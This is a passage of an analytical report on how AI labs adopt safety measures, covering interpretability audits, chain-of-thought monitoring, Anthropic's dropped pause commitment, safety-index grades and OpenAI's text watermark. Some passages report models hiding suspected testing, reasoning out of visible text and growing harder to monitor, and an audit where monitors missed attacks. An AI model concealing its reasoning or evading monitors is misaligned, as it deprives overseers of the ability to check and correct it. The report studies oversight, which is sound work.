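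Anthropic continued to use the tool. It experimented with sparse autoencoder features, alongside two other interpretability methods, in its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It used them again that spring on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on that model, the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

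Anthropic's practice does not directly contradict Google DeepMind's results. A detector that must run on millions of conversations needs to be accurate and cheap to run, whereas an investigator looking for unexpected behaviour needs ideas that can be checked in other ways. Smith and colleagues still recommended the tool for exploration. But finding something with a tool during an audit does not show that a simpler tool would have missed it.

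The later evidence is mostly unfavourable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features are real. *ObserverBench* (2026) includes a simulated audit in which 1 percent of the cases were attacks and the auditor could inspect only 2 percent. The auditor missed an average of 4.67 attacks when a sparse autoencoder guided the choice of cases, compared with 2.05 when a linear probe did. The researchers ran this comparison on one model and one set of tasks, after seeing their main results.

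Meanwhile, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on more immediate safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had previously concentrated on breaking models down into understandable parts.

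Anthropic has also developed a newer tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it helped reveal cases in which the model appeared to believe that it was being tested but did not say so. One of the lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni, had also been the first author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

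Researchers also disagree about whether they need sparse autoencoders at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most of a network's own neurons are understandable without them.

Which lab counts as the laggard depends on what the researcher measures. If the measure is basic research on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind fell behind when it cut back in 2025, though it was also a fairly early adopter, having published a set of them for its Gemma models. If the measure is their use in audits before release, Anthropic is clearly an adopter. If it is testing a tool against a less resource-intensive alternative and acting on the result, Google DeepMind looks like a leader. Asking whether each lab "uses sparse autoencoders" would miss most of this. It would also be unfair to call Anthropic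 credulous, since it used the tool alongside other tools and for a purpose that sceptics still considered reasonable.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have a person or another AI model read this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety and recommended investing in it alongside existing methods. The paper also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile.

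The technique's value depends on what researchers call monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines this broadly as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. For this technique, the model's written reasoning has to remain informative about what the model is going to do. A lab cannot guarantee that by adopting the technique, because it depends on the model and may change with the next one.

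The evidence changed considerably during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a reassuring result. In September, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) forecast that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent. OpenAI's researchers had studied two indirect measures, which they called imperfect.

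The AI Security Institute reported in December on its own pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A weakened technique may still be useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitoring as still a core approach to preventing harm from AI agents. But a lab that introduced monitoring in 2025 and changed nothing would still count as an adopter at the end of 2026, even if its monitoring had become much less protective. In the illustrative formula, if the chance that a technique works falls from 0.7 to 0.3, its net value falls from a gain of 4.5 points to a loss of 1.5, while the adoption curve stays flat.

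Iowa's farmers knew they had to replace their hybrid seed every year. Somebody has to repeat the tests of AI monitoring on each new model. A scorecard such as the AI Safety Index can show whether a lab still has a practice, but it would need separate evidence to show whether the practice still offers the same protection.

Unlike the infant formula companies, the people who promoted this technique have helped study its decline. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, contributed to OpenAI's November study while he worked there, and Joseph Bloom took part in both the 2025 paper and the AI Security Institute's report. Their involvement makes false reassurance less likely, provided that those who decide on releases take the warnings into account. They have good reason to, because OpenAI describes monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases, the arguments it makes that its systems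 are safe enough.

### The withdrawn pause commitments

It is harder to find out whether safety measures encourage bolder releases, because that requires knowing what a lab would have done without them. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute accused companies of "safety-washing", or presenting their products as safer than alternatives when the difference in the largest risks is marginal. This accusation concerns marketing and does not show that any lab released a model it would otherwise have withheld.

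Safety frameworks, however, explicitly connect safeguards to releases. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would need at each level. If Anthropic reached a level without those safeguards, it would pause development and deployment. This gave the company a strong reason to build them, but it also meant that a safeguard that only appeared to work could allow a dangerous release.

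Anthropic withdrew the general commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), point out that the original commitment had never been absolute. The first version allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency". The second had a broader clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones.

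Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- It had often been unclear whether a model had reached a given level. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

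The company also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty, because a company that would have to pause on reaching a threshold has a reason not to announce that it has reached it.

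Anthropic divided its policy into measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did and recommendations for the whole industry, which together replaced the general commitment. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it would grade itself on but did not treat as binding.

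Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered this a retreat, and one wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They found similar changes at other companies. OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also weakened its own. The reviewers thought a race to the bottom was likely if every company may relax its standards when another does. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) includes the caveat that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

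Other critics focused on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now saw little value in any lab's promises. Williams and Freund feared that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argued that a pause would have given governments and the public a credible warning, which a published report would not. They objected that Anthropic would still largely be evaluating its own work.

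Their overall judgement was still more favourable than their first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. If they were right, the commitment gave outsiders some false reassurance, and withdrawing it removed a protection that was weaker than it looked.

The commitment had been of some use. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It was able to introduce the safeguards required at that level at a reasonable cost, so it did not have to decide whether to pause without them. A researcher who recorded only that Anthropic had given up a safety measure would miss that the policy had changed what the company built, even though its promise to pause remained untested.

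According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Such a count would not have shown the withdrawal, because Anthropic still had a framework after February 2026, as did the other companies that had weakened their pledges.

Pause commitments also differ from sparse autoencoders and monitoring in that their value depends on how many other labs make them. If Anthropic's argument is correct, a pause by one lab might do little good or even some harm, whereas a pause by all the leading labs could reduce risk substantially. The number of adopters therefore matters more than it does for most safety measures, and so do the conditions attached to the commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a pause if other companies stop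 too. None has offered to pause first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger or end a pause, so every lab could adopt such a commitment without any of them ever pausing.

### Acting before there is proof

Labs can have good reason to adopt a measure before they know it works, because they continue to release models in the meantime and waiting has risks too. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a precaution. None of the three companies had shown that the danger was real, and the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice was incomplete.

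Proof may also come too late to be useful. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test how much its models could help people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An AI lab that insisted on conclusive evidence about its current model might never act.

The case for early adoption is strongest when a measure takes few resources and is easy to reverse. Suppose a lab plans to use the technique from the earlier example for five years, with the same gains and losses each year. If the lab will keep the technique for all five years even if it fails, adoption still breaks even at a 0.4 chance that the technique works. If the lab will discover a failure after one year and then stop, the expected gain is 45q − 6(1 − q), or 51q − 6, and adoption breaks even at a chance of about 0.12.

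This calculation only works if the lab can recognise a failure and is willing to give up the technique. Linear probes for harmful requests come fairly close to meeting both conditions. They take little compute to run, and developers can test them on examples with known answers and switch them off without breaking a promise. A measure against a rare catastrophe is harder to judge, because a year without a disaster is very weak evidence that the measure worked. Public commitments are harder to reverse, as the reaction to Anthropic's new policy showed.

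Using a technique early can also produce the missing evidence about whether it works. Google DeepMind's team learned about the limits of sparse autoencoders partly because it had invested in them and then compared them with a simpler method. It was also reasonable for Korbak and colleagues to recommend monitoring written reasoning in 2025, even though they thought it might not last, because they proposed it as an addition to other methods, not a replacement.

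A lab can limit the harm from false reassurance by not treating an unproven measure as a reason to release a more dangerous model. In the illustrative example, that alone would make the technique worth trying if its chance of working were above one in ten. A lab could then be right to adopt a technique with a one in five chance of working, even though it would probably make the lab's models no safer.

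## When a lab does not adopt a safety measure, is the lab at fault?

If a lab can be right to adopt an unproven technique, it can also be right to reject one. Or it may want a safety measure but lack the staff or money for it, or expect to lose customers to competitors that don't use it. A scorecard would count all of these labs as non-adopters. A researcher with an individual-blame bias would blame every case on the lab's ignorance, stubbornness or indifference.

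### The shoe that does not fit

Rogers took the distinction between individual-blame and system-blame from Caplan and Nelson (1973), social psychologists who had examined how researchers explain social problems. He compared individual-blame to telling someone whose shoe doesn't fit that something is wrong with their foot, and system-blame to looking for the fault in how the shoe was made or sold. Rogers accepted that individuals are sometimes part of the problem, but he objected that researchers settled on this explanation too readily, and that policies aimed only at individuals achieve little when the causes lie elsewhere.

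Caplan and Nelson also distinguished cause from blame. The cause of an event is a question of fact that researchers can investigate, while blame depends partly on values. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a crash but deserve no blame for it. Rogers criticized diffusion researchers for accepting other people's opinions about who was to blame and reporting them as scientific causes.

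Rogers's example of car safety shows what can follow from such a mistake. Motor accidents were the leading cause of death among Americans under 35. Until the mid-1960s, the authorities blamed them on speeding, drinking and recklessness, and ran large campaigns urging drivers to slow down and wear seat belts. The accident rate kept rising. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) then drew attention to the dangerous design of cars and roads. Federal safety laws in 1966 required more padding on dashboards, stronger bumpers, and impact absorbers in front of overpass columns. Rogers reports that the traffic fatality rate fell from then on. We can't tell from a before-and-after comparison how much of the fall was due to the laws, but a padded dashboard protects drivers whether or not they are careful.

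Drivers' behaviour still mattered. When the United States introduced a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit in late 1973 to save fuel, road deaths promptly fell to about 16 percent below their downward trend. People may also have been driving less because fuel was scarce.

In another of Rogers's cases, a large training programme in Chicago tried to make Black men from the inner city more employable. The course stressed punctuality, with little success. Caplan and Nelson found that only a quarter of the trainees had an alarm clock or a wristwatch, so most relied on somebody else to wake them. The men then had to travel to suburban workplaces through heavy traffic on unreliable public transport. Caplan and Nelson recommended giving them alarm clocks. The programme was spending thousands of dollars on training, but it rejected the suggestion as inappropriate and unrealistic. The case therefore doesn't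 show whether the clocks would have worked, and they would not have made the commute more reliable. But the trainers had tried to change the men's attitudes without checking whether they had the means to be on time.

### Why researchers tend to blame adopters

The promoters who pay for much diffusion research tend to blame their audience for non-adoption, and Rogers thought that researchers often accepted this view of the problem. He suggested that the field's name also reflected the promoters' interests, and that researchers might have called it "problem solving" or "the evaluation of innovations" if potential adopters had more influence.

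Survey methods also encourage researchers to blame the non-adopter. Diffusion researchers were skilled at interviewing potential adopters, so they looked for explanations they could find that way, such as schooling, income and farm size. They seldom asked whether the advisers had given poor information or promoted something unsuitable. Rogers quotes the sociologist Allen Barton, who called the random survey "a sociological meat-grinder" because it tears people out of their social surroundings.

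Potential adopters are also easier to reach than the officials who promote an innovation or the organisations that develop it. Caplan and Nelson asked why researchers who want to understand poverty constantly study the poor and not people who aren't. Researchers may also feel they have little hope of changing a whole system but might be able to persuade individuals.

Blaming late adopters can delay them further. Advisers who think they are stubborn stop visiting, which leaves them with less information and help. The late adopters then become even less likely to adopt, which the advisers take as proof of stubbornness.

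### Adopters with fewer resources

The equality critique is that innovations can widen inequality because richer people get a head start. Farmers with more land and money can usually adopt earlier and earn extra income before their neighbours catch up. They may use that income to expand, so an innovation that makes the average farmer richer can still leave the poorest further behind. Rogers cites a 1976 paper by Niels Röling and colleagues, who argued that diffusion research had often contributed to this inequality. Researchers had described how innovations spread under existing policies instead of running field experiments to test fairer ones.

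Late adopters may also have good reasons to wait. Rogers writes that closer analysis sometimes showed an innovation suited them less well because they had smaller farms and fewer resources. In such cases, advisers called people irrational for making a sensible choice.

Part of this critique applies to AI companies. A trial of whether a model would help a novice make a weapon is a much larger burden for a small developer than for Google, but any of these companies has the resources to write a policy that protects whistleblowers. A lack of resources therefore explains missing trials better than it explains missing policies.

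However, hybrid corn mainly benefited the farmer who planted it, whereas a safety measure mostly protects people outside the company. If a small developer cannot afford a measure, its users and the public carry the extra risk. A lack of money may excuse the developer, but everyone else still has a reason to make the measure cheaper or help pay for it.

### The Summer 2026 grades

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, overall scores ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where an A+ is 4.3 and an F is 0.

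| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
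| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

National rules cannot explain most of these differences. Anthropic and xAI are both American, but Anthropic scored about four times as high. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which the institute considers a leader in AI safety regulation. But this does not prove that the low-scoring companies care less about safety, because companies in the same country also differ in size, age, customers and business model.

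The institute itself gave a system-level explanation for some of the better conduct it found, writing that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. If a company deserves less credit for doing what the law requires, it should also deserve less blame when competition makes good conduct harder.

Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, which let anyone download a model's weights. It told Axios that businesses using its models can build in safety controls that suit their circumstances. It also warned of the risk of letting "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

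This objection has some force. One indicator covers how well a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once they have the weights. Another covers watermarking, and someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the step that adds the watermark. Mistral considers the business that deploys the model responsible for such controls. That works for a bank with a compliance department, but a criminal who downloads the same model has no reason to add any controls.

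The objection also explains only part of Mistral's score. Both indicators fall under current harms, one of six equally weighted domains. If Mistral had earned Anthropic's B- in that domain, its overall score would have risen by at most about 0.45, to 0.78. Mistral would have overtaken DeepSeek and xAI but stayed below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which have also released open-weight models. Openness may have lowered Mistral's scores in other domains too, but it does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

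Whether the grade is fair to Mistral depends on how it is used. A critic who holds the company to account for having no published framework needs to know only that the framework is missing and that Mistral could reasonably have written one. But the F does not explain Mistral's conduct, because the company would get the same grade whether it was indifferent, short of staff or convinced that such frameworks are useless. The reviewers reported that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of the most advanced AI. This is some evidence about motive, but it is consistent with both sincere disagreement and indifference.

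Grades may change a company's behaviour even if they don't explain it. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of them had now answered it, after almost no interest at first. As the institute's chair, he is not a neutral judge of this. The four companies that did not answer also received the four lowest scores. Part of the difference may reflect what companies disclosed rather than what they did, because answering the survey is itself an indicator and the answers can fill gaps in the public record.

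### OpenAI's text watermark

A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word. A text watermark uses a secret key to make some of these choices, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but anyone with the key can detect.

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI and other companies voluntarily promised the White House they would develop robust ways for users to know when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a watermarking system for text but had not released it. The tool had been ready for about a year, and releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button" (The Decoder, 2024).

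OpenAI had also commissioned a survey in April 2023 in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to internal documents that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes from the *Journal*. But The Decoder reports that nearly a third of ChatGPT users in another survey said a text detector would put them off.

On the day the story appeared, OpenAI gave its own reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described the watermark as highly accurate, even after paraphrasing. But users could easily defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking the model to insert a special character between words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also feared that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. And across a large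 volume of text, even a detector with a low false positive rate would find many watermarks that weren't there.

| Reported reason | Level | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Some users would be put off | Both | The company decided how much this mattered, but its losses depended partly on whether competitors also used watermarks |
| Staff disagreed about release | Lab | Managers could have settled the disagreement |
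| Images, audio and video came first | Lab | OpenAI considered them riskier, but it set its own priorities |
| The watermark was easy to remove | System | A poor fit between the technique and text, which is easy to reword |
| False positives would add up | System | A limit of the technique, made worse by the scale of use |
| It could stigmatise non-native speakers | System | A harm to users that depends on how teachers and employers treat a positive result |

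The loss of users is hard to classify. A critic might say that OpenAI put its growth ahead of transparency, while a defender might say that whichever company adds a watermark first will lose users to its competitors. Both can be true, and they suggest different remedies. Public criticism might change OpenAI's priorities, but only a rule or agreement that covers its competitors would remove the disadvantage of going first.

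The European Union has since introduced such a rule. Article 50 of its AI Act has required developers since 2 August 2026 to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Cobalt. The European Commission says the marking must be effective and robust "as far as technically feasible". A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. It covers text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. The European Commission reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral have signed the code.

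On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would mark text "in response to the EU AI Act". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry a watermark in the EU within weeks, but that watermarking would not be the default elsewhere. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models could switch it on for some models in any country. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could use the detector.

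The technique still had serious weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector, set to allow 1 percent false positives, caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. The detection rate fell to 17 percent when a quarter of the words had changed.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 1,000 of them carry the watermark. At an 80 percent detection rate, the detector finds 800 of these and wrongly flags about 90 of the other 9,000, so about one accusation in ten is false. If students edit their text enough to lower the detection rate to 17 percent, the detector finds 170 and still wrongly flags about 90, so more than a third of the accusations are false. OpenAI's worry about false positives was therefore reasonable, at least if people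 treat a positive result as proof of cheating.

Its concern about non-native speakers also has some support from a competitor's experience. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries a watermark, because Claude has chosen every word. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it could therefore test positive, although the ideas and argument are their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that even proofreading by Claude may leave a detectable mark, though Anthropic considers this unlikely when the changes are light.

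OpenAI adopted a watermark despite these problems once the law required one. Its own explanation and the restriction to the EU both suggest that it did so because of the law. Its earlier objections may still have been sincere, since companies also comply with rules they consider unwise. OpenAI still kept the detector from the public because it worried about false accusations.

Anthropic also cited the law when it announced its watermark in August 2026. It applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic would look more committed than OpenAI on a simple scorecard, but a researcher who credited the difference to Anthropic's values would make the same kind of mistake as the Chicago trainers, this time in the company's favour.

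Google's record counts against a purely system-level explanation. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested its watermark on part of Gemini's live traffic, found no significant difference in how users rated the answers, and published the method in 2024. A large company competing in the same market could therefore at least try watermarking before EU law required it. However, the ratings do not establish how users would react to a detector, which OpenAI's survey had asked about.

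### When system-blame becomes an excuse

Critics of diffusion research wanted to protect people with little power from unfair blame. The Chicago trainees lacked an alarm clock that cost a few dollars, whereas OpenAI had a finished tool and the money to survey people around the world about it. In the car safety case, system-blame shifted attention from drivers to the companies that designed their cars. AI labs are more like the carmakers than the drivers, because they are part of the system that affects a student wrongly accused because of a detector or a voter deceived by unmarked text.

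Labs also influence the rules they work under. The Future of Life Institute reports that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. A lab that has worked to weaken a rule cannot fairly cite the lack of a rule as a circumstance beyond its control. Whether this applies to a particular measure depends on what the lab did about that measure. In the case of watermarking, OpenAI signed the EU's code.

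Competition is a weaker excuse for a leading lab than for a farmer. One Iowa farmer among thousands could barely affect the price of corn. But when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a more capable model, it adds to the pressure on the other two. Each lab can truthfully say that it is responding to the others, but together they determine how fast the competition moves.

A lab may still be unable to slow this race alone, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its general commitment to pause. That is a reason not to blame it for every measure it doesn't take because acting alone would put it too far behind. But it can deserve blame if it opposes an arrangement under which all the labs could take the measure together, or does nothing to bring one about.

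Rogers observed that blaming individuals often suits everyone except those blamed. System-blame can be just as convenient for a powerful company, because "the market" and "the race" are not organizations that researchers can survey or that can change a policy. System-blame is useful only if it leads to someone who can act, as it did when Congress regulated the carmakers.

### Unwillingness, inability or reasoned rejection

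A lab is unwilling if it could adopt a measure at a reasonable cost and has no good objection to it, but prefers not to. It is unable if it lacks the money, staff, knowledge or technology, like the trainees without clocks. Its rejection is reasoned if it has evidence that the measure would not work or would do more harm than good in its circumstances. Rogers describes governments that criticised poor parents for having too many children and not using contraceptives. The parents wanted four or five children to work on the farm and to support them in old age, because their governments would not support them.

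| Evidence | Unwillingness | Inability | Reasoned rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the measure inside the lab | Ready, or easy to build | Attempts failed or never had enough staff | Staff tested it and found serious faults |
| Internal records from before any public criticism | Mostly about revenue or convenience | Requests for money, people or tools | Test results and discussion of harms |
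| What the lab does about the same risk | Little or nothing | A cheaper or partial version | A different measure that it thinks works better |
| What changes its decision | Pressure, or a rule that binds competitors too | Outside help or cheaper technology | Better results from the measure |

No single row of the table is enough to decide whether a lab is at fault, because a lab may have mixed motives, and a good objection can also be convenient for the lab. Internal records are the most useful evidence, but they are also the hardest to get.

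Of the possible reasons OpenAI did not adopt its watermark, inability is the easiest to dismiss. The *Journal* reported that the tool was ready in 2023, and OpenAI itself called it highly accurate.

OpenAI's reluctance was specific to text, where detection is less reliable, so general unwillingness to mark AI content is not a good explanation either. This pattern fits a reasoned rejection. OpenAI began adding signed metadata, a record of where a file came from, to DALL-E 3 images in early 2024, more than two years before the EU's requirement took effect. It also offered outside testers a tool that correctly identified about 98 percent of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5 percent of images not made by AI. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes OpenAI's tools for checking images and audio, which anyone could use by then.

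It also fits a commercial motive, because OpenAI had found that many of its users did not want a detector for text. The published evidence does not show how much each reason mattered. OpenAI gave its fullest explanation only on the day the story broke, so records of its discussions in 2023 would be much better evidence. OpenAI has a good defence, at least for the delay, if the staff who opposed release were mainly discussing translation and false accusations. If they were mainly discussing lost subscribers, the technical objections look more like a later justification.

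OpenAI's next decisions may also help show whether its reasons are technical or commercial. It says it wants to learn from the European rollout before going further. Extending the watermark to other countries after detection improves would support its technical explanation, while waiting until those countries pass their own laws would support the commercial one.

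## Can a lab's own account of what it adopted be trusted?

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation for holding back its text watermark about a year after the tool was reportedly ready. Most diffusion research also relies on accounts given after the event, in which people tell researchers what they did, when they did it and sometimes why. Rogers called memory "a rather weak reed" for establishing the date of adoption, although nearly everything else in the field depends on that date.

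### The recall problem

The most recent count available to Rogers, from 1968, covered 1,084 studies. About 88 percent were one-time surveys, 6 percent collected data at two or more points in time, and 6 percent were field experiments. In a one-time survey, the researcher can usually date an adoption only by asking the adopter. Rogers expected the accuracy of the answers to depend on how much the innovation had mattered to the adopter, how long ago the decision was, and the adopter's memory and education. He also thought innovations usually leave "deep scratches on individual minds", so a farmer may remember a change of seed better than most decisions.

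One-time surveys also make it hard to tell causes from effects. The researcher uses people's traits on the day of the interview to explain a decision they made years earlier, a problem Rogers calls "yesterday's innovativeness". For example, the first Iowa farmers to plant hybrid corn were richer than the others by the time Ryan and Gross interviewed them. Wealth may have made them more willing to try the seed, but some of that wealth may also have come from several years of better harvests. Similarly, a researcher who finds in 2026 that the labs with the largest safety teams have adopted the most safety measures doesn't know whether the teams came before the measures.

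The Columbia University researchers who studied how doctors took up a new antibiotic, tetracycline, checked the doctors' answers against dated prescriptions at pharmacies. Many doctors said they had started using the drug earlier than the prescriptions indicated, perhaps because they wanted to seem up to date. But the researchers had looked at only a 10 percent sample of the prescriptions, so they would usually have missed a doctor's first one. If each prescription had a one in ten chance of being in the sample, the first to appear would on average be the doctor's tenth. Rogers accepted that the sampling alone might explain the discrepancy. The pharmacy records were independent of the doctors' memories, but sampling them this way biased the adoption dates towards being too late.

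### Checking what farmers say

Agricultural economists have since found better ways to test what farmers tell them. *Estimating the Productivity Impacts of Technology Adoption in the Presence of Misclassification* (Wossen et al., 2018) compared farmers' answers with DNA tests of their crops. It found 25 percent false negatives, where farmers had adopted an improved variety but did not report it, and 10 percent false positives, where they reported a variety that the test did not confirm. A farmer can make either mistake without lying or forgetting, since varieties can look alike and neighbours may swap seed without knowing what it is.

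Farmers in Mozambique were more likely to overstate their use of farming practices than to understate it. *Measuring Agricultural Knowledge and Adoption* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2014) used a survey of 4,000 households in the Zambezi Valley. Interviewers asked farmers about their use of intercropping (growing different crops together), mulching (covering the soil, for example with crop residue) and strip tillage (loosening only narrow strips of soil for planting), then checked the fields before harvest. The farmers did not know about the field visits until the interview was over.

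Farmers who managed a single plot answered correctly about mulching and strip tillage 85 to 95 percent of the time. They were correct about intercropping, the most common practice, about 80 percent of the time. Nearly all the errors about intercropping were overclaims, with 17 to 20 percent of answers reporting intercropping that the visitors did not find.

The researchers had added an invented practice, "planting in squares", to the list, and only six people claimed to use it, so these farmers were not simply agreeing with whatever the interviewer suggested. Farmers who had taken a course on a practice reported more accurately whether they knew it, but less accurately whether they used it. Perhaps they felt they ought to be using it, or counted a half-hearted attempt as use.

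Kondylis and colleagues also found that farmers left out much of what they knew when asked to list techniques from memory. When the interviewer read out the names, accuracy on intercropping rose by 34 percentage points for men and 38 for women. If a respondent doesn't mention something in answer to an open question, that is weak evidence that they don't know or do it.

Both studies mainly tested answers about current or recent practice. *Using experimental manipulation of questionnaire design and a Kenyan panel* (Munro, 2020) tested longer memories. In 2018, interviewers asked Kenyan farmers how they had adapted their farming to changes in the climate since 2003–04. The same farmers had answered detailed questions about their methods in several surveys over that period. The changes they recalled only weakly matched the differences between their earlier survey answers and their 2018 ones.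 Some categories, such as "adjustments to livestock management", were hard to match with the earlier questions, so the farmers' memories may have been somewhat better than the comparison suggests.

### What such errors do to a count of nine labs

Suppose five of the nine labs in the AI Safety Index have actually adopted a technique, and a survey misses 25 percent of the adopters and wrongly counts 10 percent of the others as adopters. These rates are borrowed from the DNA study for illustration. If the study's percentages are shares of all farmers, rather than of adopters and non-adopters separately, the farmers' error rates were higher.

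The number of adopters that the survey would find on average is:

5 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.10 = 4.15

This is not far from the truth. But if the errors are independent, the chance that the survey classifies all nine labs correctly is only:

0.75⁵ × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.16

The survey would produce the correct total of five about 28 percent of the time. In nearly half of those cases, the total would be correct only because errors cancelled out, such as one missed adopter and one non-adopter wrongly counted as an adopter.

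An economist with reports from thousands of farmers and known error rates could correct the total number of adopters. That would be little help to someone studying nine labs, who usually wants to know which labs have adopted the technique. The error rates for labs are also unknown and may be quite different from the farmers'.

| Type of error (illustrative) | Adopters missed | Non-adopters credited | Average count (truth: 5) | Chance that all nine are right |
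|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the DNA study | 25% | 10% | 4.15 | 16% |
| Overclaiming | 0% | 50% | 7 | 6% |
| Secrecy | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 3% |
| Overclaiming and secrecy | 50% | 50% | 4.5 | 0.2% |

When some labs overclaim and others keep what they adopted secret, the average count is closer to the truth than it is with the farmers' error rates, but the survey is no more accurate about each lab than a coin toss. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that the individual answers are accurate.

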